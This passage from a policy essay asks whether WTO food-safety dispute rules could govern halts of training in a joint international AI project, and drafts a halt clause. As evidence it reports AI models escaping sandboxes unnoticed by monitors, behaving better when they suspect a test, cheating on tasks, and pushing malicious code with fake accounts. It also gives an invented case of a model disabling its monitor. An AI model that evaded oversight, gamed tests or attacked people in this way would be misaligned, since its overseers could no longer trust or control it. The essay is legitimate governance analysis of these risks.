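| Sandeels (UK) | Mar 2024 | Apr 2024 | Apr 2025 | 1.0 | EU on English waters (proportionality); UK on Scottish waters | Both closures kept |

### How often respondents have won

In all eleven WTO disputes, the panel ruled at least partly against the health measure, and in nine of them the panel's main conclusion stood. In the other two, the second hormone dispute and the Fukushima dispute, the Appellate Body reversed the panel but did not decide that the measures were lawful. So none of these governments has won a ruling that its measure met the treaty's scientific requirements. In 2010, Australia lost a further SPS case over New Zealand apples, and the United States lost one over Chinese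 poultry.

No respondent has fully succeeded under Article 5.7 either. Japan failed twice, and the EC's member states failed in the GM crops dispute. The EC came closest in 2008, when the Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding against its provisional bans but did not rule that the bans qualified. A joint AI project that copied the article would have precedents for several ways a provisional halt can fail, but none for one that passed.

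Governments have done better on individual claims. After losing the salmon case, Australia wrote new import rules, which Canada also challenged. According to the WTO's one-page case summaries (2013), the panel accepted in February 2000 that science justified treating salmon differently from other fish, so the rules no longer breached Article 5.5. Australia still lost under Article 5.1 because it released salmon from quarantine only in "consumer-ready" form, and none of the panel's experts could find a reason for this in Australia's risk assessment. The panel thought special packaging would protect Australia's fish well enough and let in much more salmon.

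That was one of the few clear successes for a complainant under Article 5.6, which asks whether a milder measure would work. The Appellate Body reversed findings under this article in the original salmon case and in the disputes over fruit varieties and Fukushima. Mexico won most of its claims against Costa Rica, but the panel held that it had not proved its claim under Article 5.6. The pattern is discouraging for a joint AI project, where the members who want to resume work will usually propose a milder safeguard. They could more easily prove that the halting member's risk assessment was poor, but that member could then write a better one.

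### Close review under a deferential standard

*The Changing Faces of Deference under the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, a 2025 essay in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that panels do not leave governments as much room as they are supposed to. It finds that SPS panels examine risk assessments so closely that they sometimes almost redo them, and that this "invariably leads to findings of violation". Panels have used the same standard under the TBT Agreement, the treaty on other product rules, with very different results. The respondents won on essential issues in recent disputes over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco and the EU's rules on biofuels.

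Governments may have lost the SPS disputes because their measures were poorly justified. Australian officials had not finished assessing the risk from salmon, and Austria banned maize that the EC's own committees had cleared. Costa Rica was guarding against a disease that was probably already present in some of its own avocados. Even a tribunal that deferred heavily to these governments could have ruled against them.

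The choice of cases probably affects the outcomes too. Litigation is expensive, so a government usually sues only if it expects to win, and a state with good science can often persuade the exporter to drop the matter. The disputes that reach a panel are therefore probably a poor guide to how a well-supported measure would fare. But governments choose their TBT cases in much the same way, so selection doesn't easily explain the contrast between the two treaties.

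It can also leave pretexts without a ruling. In *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application*, Prévost (2023) gives a "glaring example" of misuse. China put up customs barriers against Lithuanian food after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in its capital. The EU took the dispute to a panel but later let it lapse, so no tribunal ruled on it.

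Prévost puts more weight on the panels. She writes that the panels were intrusive in the early disputes, while the Appellate Body was more realistic about how often scientists disagree. In her view, strict review also makes states less willing to comply. She points out that the losing side resisted most in the hormone and GM crops disputes, where the measures reflected consumers' fears. The EC was also rich enough to withstand retaliation, which may explain its resistance just as well.

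The weakness of the measures seems to explain most of the results. Eight of the eleven WTO disputes went to appeal, and the Appellate Body changed the overall outcome in only two of them. Intrusive review by panels probably determined the outcome in closer cases, such as the second hormone dispute. The treaties' wording may explain part of the contrast with TBT disputes, because the SPS Agreement requires a risk assessment, which panels can examine for flaws. In a joint AI project, a member with a careful assessment might therefore do much better than the record suggests, though nobody has yet shown this at the WTO.

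### How long the cases took

The median WTO dispute in the table took three years. Three of the four oldest took about two years, but all the later ones took at least two and a half. The avocado dispute took five years, even without an appeal.

Some of the delay comes before a panel exists. Brazil and the United States held consultations on 25 September 2026 about American import duties, which are not an SPS matter. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States objected when Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November. A respondent may object once, so Brazil would have to ask again at a later meeting.

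WTO rules contain a faster timetable for urgent cases, including those about perishable goods. It cuts the wait before a panel request from 60 days to 20 and gives panels a three-month target for their reports. The disputes over fresh salmon and avocados, which are both perishable, took three and five years. The sandeel arbitration was much quicker, partly because the TCA sets short deadlines and allows no appeal.

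A losing state also gets time to comply. After the WTO adopted the first hormone ruling, the EC had 15 months to change its law, with a deadline of May 1999 (Quimbee, *European Communities—Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products*). Retaliation therefore began about three and a half years after the first complaint.

### What the winner receives

In the avocado dispute, the system worked as its designers intended. Costa Rica halted imports in April 2015, and the panel ruled against it on 13 April 2022, according to Mondaq. FreshPlaza's *Mexican avocados Costa Rica lifts restrictions on the fruit after seven years* reports that President Rodrigo Chaves then lifted the restriction. Costa Rica complied without facing retaliation or a second case.

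Mexican growers still received no compensation for the seven years they could not sell in Costa Rica. The WTO panel presumed, as the rules require, that the violation had harmed Mexico, but it recommended only that Costa Rica bring its measures into line with the treaty. A losing state that does not comply in time can offer compensation, usually by lowering other trade barriers, but this is voluntary and applies only to the future. Retaliation covers only harm after the compliance deadline, so a state that keeps an unlawful measure until the deadline and then drops it faces no penalty.

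These rules would have little effect on a halt that lasted only weeks. Suppose a member of a joint AI project stopped a training run for six weeks so that a company at home could catch up. Under the ordinary timetable, the halt would end before the other members could ask for a panel. They might still win a ruling two or three years later, but there would be no measure left to withdraw and no later losses to justify retaliation. The member could also lift the halt and impose another for a slightly different reason.

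The same rules protect a halt made in good faith, because nobody could force the project to restart a dangerous run while the case was pending. The WTO's timetable therefore favours whoever stops the work, whether or not they are sincere.

### How most concerns end without a case

Most SPS disagreements never reach a panel. A government that objects to another's measure can raise it in the SPS Committee, where all WTO members meet three times a year. According to a WTO (2026) news item on the November 2026 meeting, members had raised 640 such concerns since 1995, not counting new ones at that meeting. They had reported 326 as resolved and 75 as partly resolved, together 63% of the total. In the Council for Trade in Goods, which hears complaints about a wider range of trade barriers, the share was only 35% of 241 concerns, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification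 reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

The committee has no power to order anything. It is useful because officials who understand the subject have to answer questions in front of other governments, often while a rule is still a draft. *Lukasz Gruszczynski, Joanne Scott, The WTO Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Sulyok, 2023), a review of Gruszczynski's commentary on the treaty, reports that he regards this work as largely overlooked. He describes the committee as a place where governments exchange information, review each other's measures and develop guidance on the rules.

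The 63% figure is uncertain because it depends on what governments tell the WTO. For its 2026 update, the WTO Secretariat asked 39 members about concerns they had stopped raising, and 25 replied. Some concerns that nobody has reported on may be over, while an exporter may call a concern resolved because it found another market. The figure also doesn't show how long a solution took.

Some concerns go on for decades. By March 2025, members had complained 53 times since June 2004 about import restrictions over BSE, or mad cow disease, according to Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025). The number of concerns raised per meeting rose from 71 in November 2025 to 79 in June 2026, according to Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026). Members raised 78 in November 2026, only five of them new. The new concerns included Colombia's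 refusal to recognise Chile as free of bird flu and EU limits on copper in preserved eggs.

A joint AI project would have far fewer members and could call such a meeting within days. The meeting would probably help most when the halting member was sincere and the others either had misunderstood its evidence or knew of a test that would settle the question. A member acting on a pretext could keep answering questions for as long as the delay was useful to it.

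### An appeal tribunal with no members

The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case and has none. Prévost explains that the United States has blocked appointments since 2017, which it can do because they require consensus. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO. The United States refused again. It said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 of the Appellate Body creating rights and obligations that governments never agreed to.

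A state that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the empty Appellate Body, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". Appeals in 25 disputes were waiting at the end of 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). Panama appealed this way in January 2025, after a panel ruled against its restrictions on food from Costa Rica. The Appellate Body's lack of members has removed the main check on intrusive panels, since it issued the two rulings that helped respondents most, in 2008 and 2019. But it also lets a respondent escape any panel ruling, including a correct one.

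Some members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participants. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, call it a stop-gap and expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years. Governments are also discussing broader reforms, and at a session in October 2026 they considered making panel reports final, which would end appeals.

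The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (March 2026), a ministerial statement, lists 34 MPIA participants, counting the EU as one. They include seven of the nine founders in MacAskill's design for a joint AI project, with Germany and the Netherlands covered through the EU. The other two founders are South Korea and the United States, the majority shareholder. If the project needed every member's consent to appoint its judges, any member could disable the tribunal in the same way, and the member with the most to lose from its rulings would have the strongest reason to do so.

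## Whether evidence about AI risk can meet the standard

Even a tribunal with a full set of judges could uphold a halt only if the evidence supported it. Under rules like the SPS Agreement's, a member that stopped a joint AI project would need a risk assessment or, if the evidence was insufficient for one, grounds for a provisional measure. In 2026, AI companies and governments published a great deal about the dangers of frontier models, so it is possible to examine how such evidence would fare under these rules.

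A risk assessment supporting a halt on training would have to name a harm, evaluate the danger of that harm if the work continues, and rely on evidence about the model in question or one shown to resemble it. Most evidence about AI fits the treaty's definition of risk assessment for food, which requires only an evaluation of the potential for harm, better than its stricter definition for pests and diseases.

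| Evidence | Specific to the model? | Possibility or likelihood? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Yes | Mostly possibility | Yes, if they have access to the model |
| Behaviour tests | Yes | A rate, but only under test conditions | Yes, with access, though they may explain the results differently |
| Incident investigations | Yes, but newer models may have replaced it | Possibility in practice; the rate is hard to work out | Only with the developer's logs |
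| Developers' risk reports | Yes, for models that exist | Likelihood, in words | Partly, because developers redact them |
| Expert forecasts | No | Likelihood, as a number | Hardly at all |

### What a model can do

In August 2026 the AI company OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said this after testing Astra for that specific danger. Despite the similar wording, its uncertainty therefore differs from the theoretical uncertainty that the Appellate Body rejected in the hormone case, which always remains because nobody can rule out everything. OpenAI had pertinent information but no firm conclusion, which is roughly the situation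 Article 5.7 describes.

A week later, OpenAI's rival Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies were judging different models, so both could have been right.

Governments can run such tests too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, told several models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. A second AI system monitored their actions but could not read their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm 45% of the time, against less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused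 equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

These figures show that the model can evade a weak monitor when told to, but not how often it would try unprompted or what it would do next. They might be enough to show a potential for harm under the food definition. Under the pest definition, the halting member would still need evidence of how likely the model is to use this ability and how well stronger sandboxes work.

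Anthropic's biology tests of the same model raise a different difficulty, the lack of a numerical threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise thought they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold for biological danger. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what score would have crossed it. WTO law does not require a numerical threshold, so the lack of one would not defeat a halt, but it would make it harder to tell whether the halting member applied the same standard to its own companies' models.

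### How a model behaves under test

Other tests measure what a model tends to do. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes this as a lower tendency to escape. That lower tendency is compatible with AISI's 45%, because a model can become better at escaping while becoming less inclined to do so.

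Companies already stop work because of alignment tests, which check whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. OpenAI put Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block the model before OpenAI's own staff used it. In September 2026 the company shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. That evidence was specific to the model, and a member of a joint project with similar results would have a respectable case for stopping the tested model's release. A halt on training would need a further argument, because more training might correct the fault.

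A rate of 3.1% may not be the measure of likelihood that was missing in the salmon case, because newer models often recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though it did not necessarily behave differently in all of them. In Anthropic's own audit, investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. They found that in 43% of transcripts, treating the situation as a test shaped a substantive choice the model made, as cited in Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The figure for three other recent models was between 32% and 36%. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

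A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told that its behaviour is being measured. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave a task that invites cheating to Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days on one artificial task and calls it very tentative.

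Japan's studies of infected apples failed because the disease could spread more easily in the laboratory conditions than in an orchard. Evaluation awareness, where a model suspects it is being tested, often has the opposite effect and makes the model look safer than it is. A good result is therefore weak evidence against a halt, and a bad result is more worrying if the model suspected a test. Both points help a member that wants to stop work, whatever its motive.

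But some models misbehave because they think their situation isn't real. After the incident described below, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the events in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. A tribunal could reasonably accept that, because a model that wrongly decides its surroundings are fake can do real damage.

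### What incidents add

The original incident took place in July 2026. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no harm resulted.

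This evidence comes from observed behaviour and is specific to the model, but the rate is harder to use. The behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, but that rate applies only to a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, when used inside the company, worked around safety controls or switched off permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Neither figure gives the probability of a catastrophe. An assessment would have to explain how such behaviour could lead to serious harm, much as the panel in the apple dispute traced the bacteria from orchard to tree.

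Incidents can also stay hidden for months. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. That prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the scan found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026, which the scan had missed. Staff came across those transcripts while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Few outsiders could have run these searches, so a member without access to the logs would have to rely on the developer to find evidence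 against its own product.

The evidence's other weakness is its age. AISI and Anthropic published their investigations on 23 October, about three months after the incident. By 9 November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, two versions later. As with the hormone MGA, a member that relied on the incident would have to show that the new model resembled the old one. Järviniemi and colleagues offer some support for this, since they found similar behaviour in models from several companies. But newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of being tested. Under the 2008 hormone ruling, a member could base its assessment on either explanation if it reasoned carefully from the evidence.

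### Developers' own assessments

The documents closest to a risk assessment in the WTO sense are developers' reports on their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes ways in which a misaligned model could cause catastrophic harm, assesses how likely the model is to have the necessary abilities and inclinations, and considers how far monitoring and other precautions would help. Anthropic calls it "unlikely" that its models have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" that they have severe, pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed. If they did, it considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These judgements are in words rather than numbers, but WTO tribunals accept qualitative assessments.

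A report like this would usually be evidence against a halt. Austria lost the GM crops dispute largely because scientific committees had already found the maize safe. A member of an AI project would have more to work with than Austria did, because Anthropic lists the main weaknesses of its own case: its models might have stronger covert abilities, and be more often aware of being tested, than it believes, and some kinds of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Vague doubt would not be enough, but a member could produce evidence that one of these limitations applied to the model in question.

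The member could also accept the report's facts and still stop the work. In its report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low", though higher than for previous models. The rating for Mythos 5.2 is "low". Under SPS rules each state chooses its own level of protection, so a member that had committed in advance to accepting only very low risk could cite the "low" rating as a reason to halt. The others might think this absurdly strict, but they could win a challenge only by proposing a milder measure that achieved the same level of protection, or by showing that the member tolerated similar risks at home.

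Outsiders can check these reports only in part. Anthropic redacted passages of the Mythos Preview report that it thought might assist misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. The ratings also depend on judgement, and a developer has a financial interest in favourable ones. Mowshowitz calls decisions about whether a slightly stronger model has crossed a threshold "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. He tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low, but he disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for autonomy. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

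### What experts expect

Forecasts are the most direct estimates of likelihood, but they are the least useful evidence under these rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects several. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

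None of these numbers is about a particular model or training run or can be traced to studies of one, so they would fail for the same reason as Dr Lucier's cancer estimate. They could still help a member show how bad the harm might be.

### Models that nobody has trained yet

When a model already exists, the combined evidence is often enough for an adequate assessment. Researchers can test what Mythos 5.2 can do, observe it in use and describe in words how likely various harms are. Others may dispute the results, but the 2008 ruling requires only a respectable assessment, not a consensus. A member that wanted to stop the release or internal use of such a model would normally have to meet Article 5.1, and could not claim that the evidence was insufficient merely because it disliked the assessment's conclusion.

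A joint project's next training run is valuable mostly because it would produce a model that does not yet exist. Anthropic concedes in its August report that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Scher and colleagues propose an international ban on training runs above a fixed amount of computing. They set the limit low because, as they admit, nobody knows what scale would produce dangerous abilities.

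Recent models show that one version is a poor guide to the next. Claude Mythos 5 reached outside a weakened sandbox 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. AISI also tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网 reports that earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40. A risk assessment based on the older models would have badly overestimated the newer models' risk in the first case and badly underestimated it in the second.

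A halt imposed before a training run starts will therefore usually have to be provisional. Many halts early in a run will be too, although the evidence improves each time developers test the partly trained model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself, which makes provisional halts more important than they used to be. Article 5.7 is meant for gaps in otherwise familiar science in trade law, but an equivalent rule in a joint AI project would be the normal basis for stopping a training run.

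One can object that the exception would then replace the rule, because if nobody can adequately assess an untrained model, the evidence is always insufficient and any government can meet the main condition for a provisional measure. A government that wanted its own companies to catch up could stop each training run before it began and never have to produce a risk assessment.

The other three conditions of Article 5.7 would have to limit when a member could justify a halt. The member would need some evidence that a risk may exist. The newness of a model would not count, but a finding that the previous model had learned to evade its monitor might. Because the member would have to seek more information and review the halt, it would also have to say what it wanted to find out, and the other members could see whether it was trying.

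AISI's response to its own incident suggests that such duties are workable. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and said that before resuming them it would tighten internet access, monitor the tests in real time, and redesign the tests and their environments. On 1 October, about eight weeks after publishing its report on the incident, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most testing.

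The duties to test and review limit how long a member can halt the work on a pretext, but they do little to prevent it from starting a halt. The member would find it increasingly awkward to continue once the tests it had asked for found no problem, or once the others could show that it had not run them. However, it will nearly always be able to cite some alarming finding about an earlier model to start a halt, and the duty to review gives no protection before the first review.

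### When more testing does not settle the question

The Appellate Body expects insufficient evidence to be temporary, but evidence about AI may not improve with time. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation could all get worse as models improve. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Models that can solve hard problems without written reasoning leave less for an investigator to read. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

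More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. If a model can detect that it is being tested, a thousand good results may be little better evidence than ten. Under the apple ruling, a state can still rely on Article 5.7 in such a case, where extensive research has failed to produce reliable results. A provisional halt could therefore become permanent in effect, even if the member did the required research and reviewed the halt honestly every few months, because each review could find that the evidence was still insufficient.

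This would not be an abuse if the danger was serious and the tests were unreliable, but it would leave a tribunal with little to decide. Each review should focus on whether the research was making progress, for example by reading models' internal activity or by finding a test that the models did not recognise as a test. If it was not, the members would be deciding whether to accept a risk they could not measure, and the SPS Agreement leaves that choice to governments.

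### Halts that stop the tests

A halt on training can also prevent research into the risk that prompted it, a problem that did not arise in the disputes over apples and beef. Scientists could study fire blight in American orchards while Japan kept the fruit out. But the most direct way to learn what a larger model will do is to train it, which the halt forbids. Without that experiment, the halting member may be unable to justify its fears, and the other members may be unable to disprove them.

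Testing can itself be dangerous. Mythos 5 attacked real people during an evaluation, and OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. AISI's pause was reasonable, but it temporarily cut off one source of evidence on whether such models were safe. A member that refuses to allow a risky test may therefore be sincere, but it could also be using the danger as a pretext.

The problem is less severe if the halt covers only further training. Researchers can keep studying the partly trained model in a secure facility, and smaller experiments may show whether a worrying tendency grows with scale. If training has not begun, researchers can study only older or smaller models, and the results may not carry over to the planned model. The project could then train in short stages and test after each, but that would partly lift the halt, and a member that feared a sudden change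 would not be reassured.

Some halts avoid the circularity because they do not depend on learning more about the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. Much of that work could continue during the pause, and anyone with access could check whether it was finished. Better precautions lower the likelihood of harm even if nobody learns more about what the model would do without them.

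## A halt clause built on these rules, tried on three cases

In *Can Article 5.7 of the WTO SPS Agreement be a Model*, Niu (2007) proposed that governments apply the four conditions of Article 5.7 outside trade law, to environmental and health risks in general. The conditions are simpler than most accounts of the precautionary principle, one of which has ten elements. The WTO's members, then about 150, had also already accepted them. A joint AI project could borrow the conditions for the same reasons.

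However, Niu would also replace "insufficient evidence" with "scientific uncertainty" and keep a measure in force for as long as research produced nothing new. This would be a mistake for AI, because some uncertainty about a new model will always remain, and a member could use it to prolong a halt indefinitely. A halt clause needs to require evidence of a particular danger, set an end date, and include the duties of consistency and least restriction.

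### The draft clause

Such a clause could begin by allowing any founding member to halt training or other development work by giving the project written notice. Work would stop that day, day 0, and six conditions would apply:

1. Stated risk. The notice must name a serious harm, explain how the halted work could cause it, and cite evidence that this may happen.
2. Available information. By day 2, the member must share the evidence it relied on. The project and its contractors must give all members the test results and access they need to check it.
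3. Research plan. By day 7, the member must say which tests or precautions would allow work to resume, who will carry them out and how long they will take. The halt does not cover this work. If the plan is inadequate, the project's safety team may replace it.
4. Review date. A standing panel must rule by day 30, and the halt then ends unless the panel upholds it. The panel may extend a halt by up to 60 days at a time if the member shows that the danger remains and the research is making progress.
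5. Consistency. By day 2, the member must stop comparable work in its own territory, including work by companies, or show that it does not carry the same danger. It must allow the project to inspect.
6. No less restrictive alternative. The halt must end if a milder measure is reasonably available and achieves the level of protection that the member registered when it joined. Any member may propose one by day 14, and the safety team must assess it by day 21.

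The panel would decide whether the member had met these conditions, without asking why the member acted. It could rule early if a member broke one of them. If the panel ended a halt for inconsistency, another member could adopt the halt on the same evidence, but it would have to meet the same conditions, and the time already elapsed would still count.

| Condition | SPS rule and dispute | Main change for AI |
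|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | Article 5.1; hormones in beef | Evidence may come from an earlier model if the member shows that the two are alike |
| Available information | Article 5.7; the missing data on the hormone MGA | Developers must hand over their data |
| Research plan | Article 5.7; fruit varieties | The plan is due in a week, and the tests continue during the halt |
| Review date | Article 5.7; fruit varieties and the second hormone dispute | Fixed dates replace a "reasonable period" |
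| Consistency | Article 5.5; salmon | The member's own laboratories and companies are the main comparison |
| No less restrictive alternative | Article 5.6; salmon and Fukushima food | Members register their level of protection in advance, and the safety team assesses alternatives |

Articles 4 and 13 of the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994) are also useful here. Under Article 4, an importing state must accept an exporting state's safeguard as equivalent if the exporter demonstrates that it gives the same protection, and the exporter must allow reasonable access for inspection and testing. The draft clause makes access mutual, so the halting member has to open its laboratories too. Article 13 requires states to take reasonable steps to ensure that private bodies in their territory comply. Under a similar rule, a government could not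 avoid the comparison by saying that the work at home belonged to a company.

### Why the limits are in days

WTO disputes take years, but a joint AI project needs time limits based on how long testing and repairs take. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident lasted two weeks, and the UK AI Security Institute needed about eight weeks after its incident report to make its tests safe enough to resume. Thirty days is therefore enough for roughly one round of tests and a short hearing, and a 60-day extension allows time to rebuild something.

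Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses similar reasoning to set a notice period for leaving an AI treaty. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This would give the other states time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. A project would have to revise such limits as the work they depend on became faster or slower.

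The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also offers a precedent for 30 days. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, the head of the treaty's technical body could change important thresholds in an emergency for up to 30 days. After that, the change would need the Executive Council's approval.

### Invented case: a model that switches off its monitor

Suppose a project is halfway through training a large model. One member's evaluators give the unfinished model a long software task in a copy of the project's computer system. In 12 of 50 runs, the model switches off the program that monitors it. The member halts training the same day.

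The halting member says in its notice that a more capable version could disable the real monitor and use the project's computers unnoticed. This evidence concerns the model itself, so it avoids the main weakness of the EC's cancer studies in the hormone case. Other members object that the test was artificial, as Japan's experiments on apples were. The halting member replies that the copy gave the model the same permissions it has during training. By day 2 the halting member has shared the transcripts, and another member's researchers repeat the test and see the behaviour in nine of 50 runs. The first two conditions are met.

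On day 7 the member submits a plan to find out whether the model behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being tested, and to design a monitor the model cannot switch off. The work will take about seven weeks. The member has also stopped a company in its own country from training a smaller model with similar methods.

The other members propose resuming training with the monitor on separate computers that the model cannot reach. On day 21, the safety team reports that this setup would probably achieve the halting member's registered level, a very low risk of a model escaping supervision, but that nobody has built it yet. The setup is therefore not reasonably available, so the panel upholds the halt on day 28 and extends it for up to 60 days. Engineers finish the separate monitor after five weeks, and training resumes, even though researchers still don't know why the model switched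 off the old one.

### Invented case: a halt by a member that is behind

Now suppose a member's leading company is a year behind the project's contractor. The company is training a model at home with slightly less than 10²⁷ FLOP (total calculations), the amount above which Forethought's draft treaty requires the project's permission. The member halts the project's larger run, citing published experiments in which other developers' models hid their abilities from evaluators.

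The case for the stated risk is weak but has some support, because the project trains its model with similar methods. The research plan is worse, because the member proposes a year-long survey of the literature on deception, which would not show whether this model hides its abilities. Japan's plan to learn from its fruit imports had the same fault. The safety team replaces the survey with a three-week test and leaves the halt in place, in line with Lang's argument about neglected research.

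The halt fails on consistency. The member refuses to stop its company, arguing that the company's model is smaller and its security better. But the two models are close in size, the company uses the methods described as dangerous in the notice, and the member won't let inspectors check the security. On day 9 the panel rules that the member has broken the fifth condition. The other members have two days to adopt the halt, none does, and work resumes on day 11.

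The panel does not need to decide whether the government was lying or ministers sincerely trusted their own company more than a foreign contractor. If they had also stopped the company's work, the halt could have lasted until day 30, but the company would not have caught up in the meantime. The consistency rule mainly reduces what a government can gain from a pretext, which is easier than proving that the government used one.

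A danger can be real even if the member pointing it out is a hypocrite. Adoption by another member is meant to deal with this. Several members that were behind could still take turns, but each would have to stop its own comparable work, and they would share only 30 days before the panel's ruling.

### Invented case: sound evidence at a convenient time

Finally, suppose a member's company is competing to become the project's next contractor, and the founders will vote in three weeks. In a controlled trial with harmless materials, the member's evaluators find that the current contractor's unfinished model helps people with no training in biology complete a difficult step in making a dangerous virus. The member waits five weeks after the trial before halting the run. A newspaper then obtains a message in which a minister calls the timing "perfect".

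The panel upholds the halt because the member meets every condition. Other members repeat the trial and get the same result. The member has stopped its company's comparable work, and it plans to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model and retest it within 25 days. The others suggest finishing the training and restricting who can use the model. The safety team finds that this would not protect against theft of the finished model, a danger that the member's registered level of protection covers.

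The minister's message does not change the result because the panel, as in the hormone case, looks at the evidence, not officials' motives. The model's help with a virus is equally dangerous whoever benefits from the halt, and lifting the halt to punish the minister would expose every member to that danger.

The five-week delay does matter, because it bears on the evidence. If the member tolerated the danger for five weeks, the panel should ask what changed. A good answer would be that the model had become more capable since then and the latest results were worse. The project could also require members to report dangerous test results within two days and penalise those who don't. It could hold the contract vote on the planned date and disregard the delay caused by the halt. These rules would reduce the member's advantage without restarting dangerous work.

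### When a stricter test is worth it

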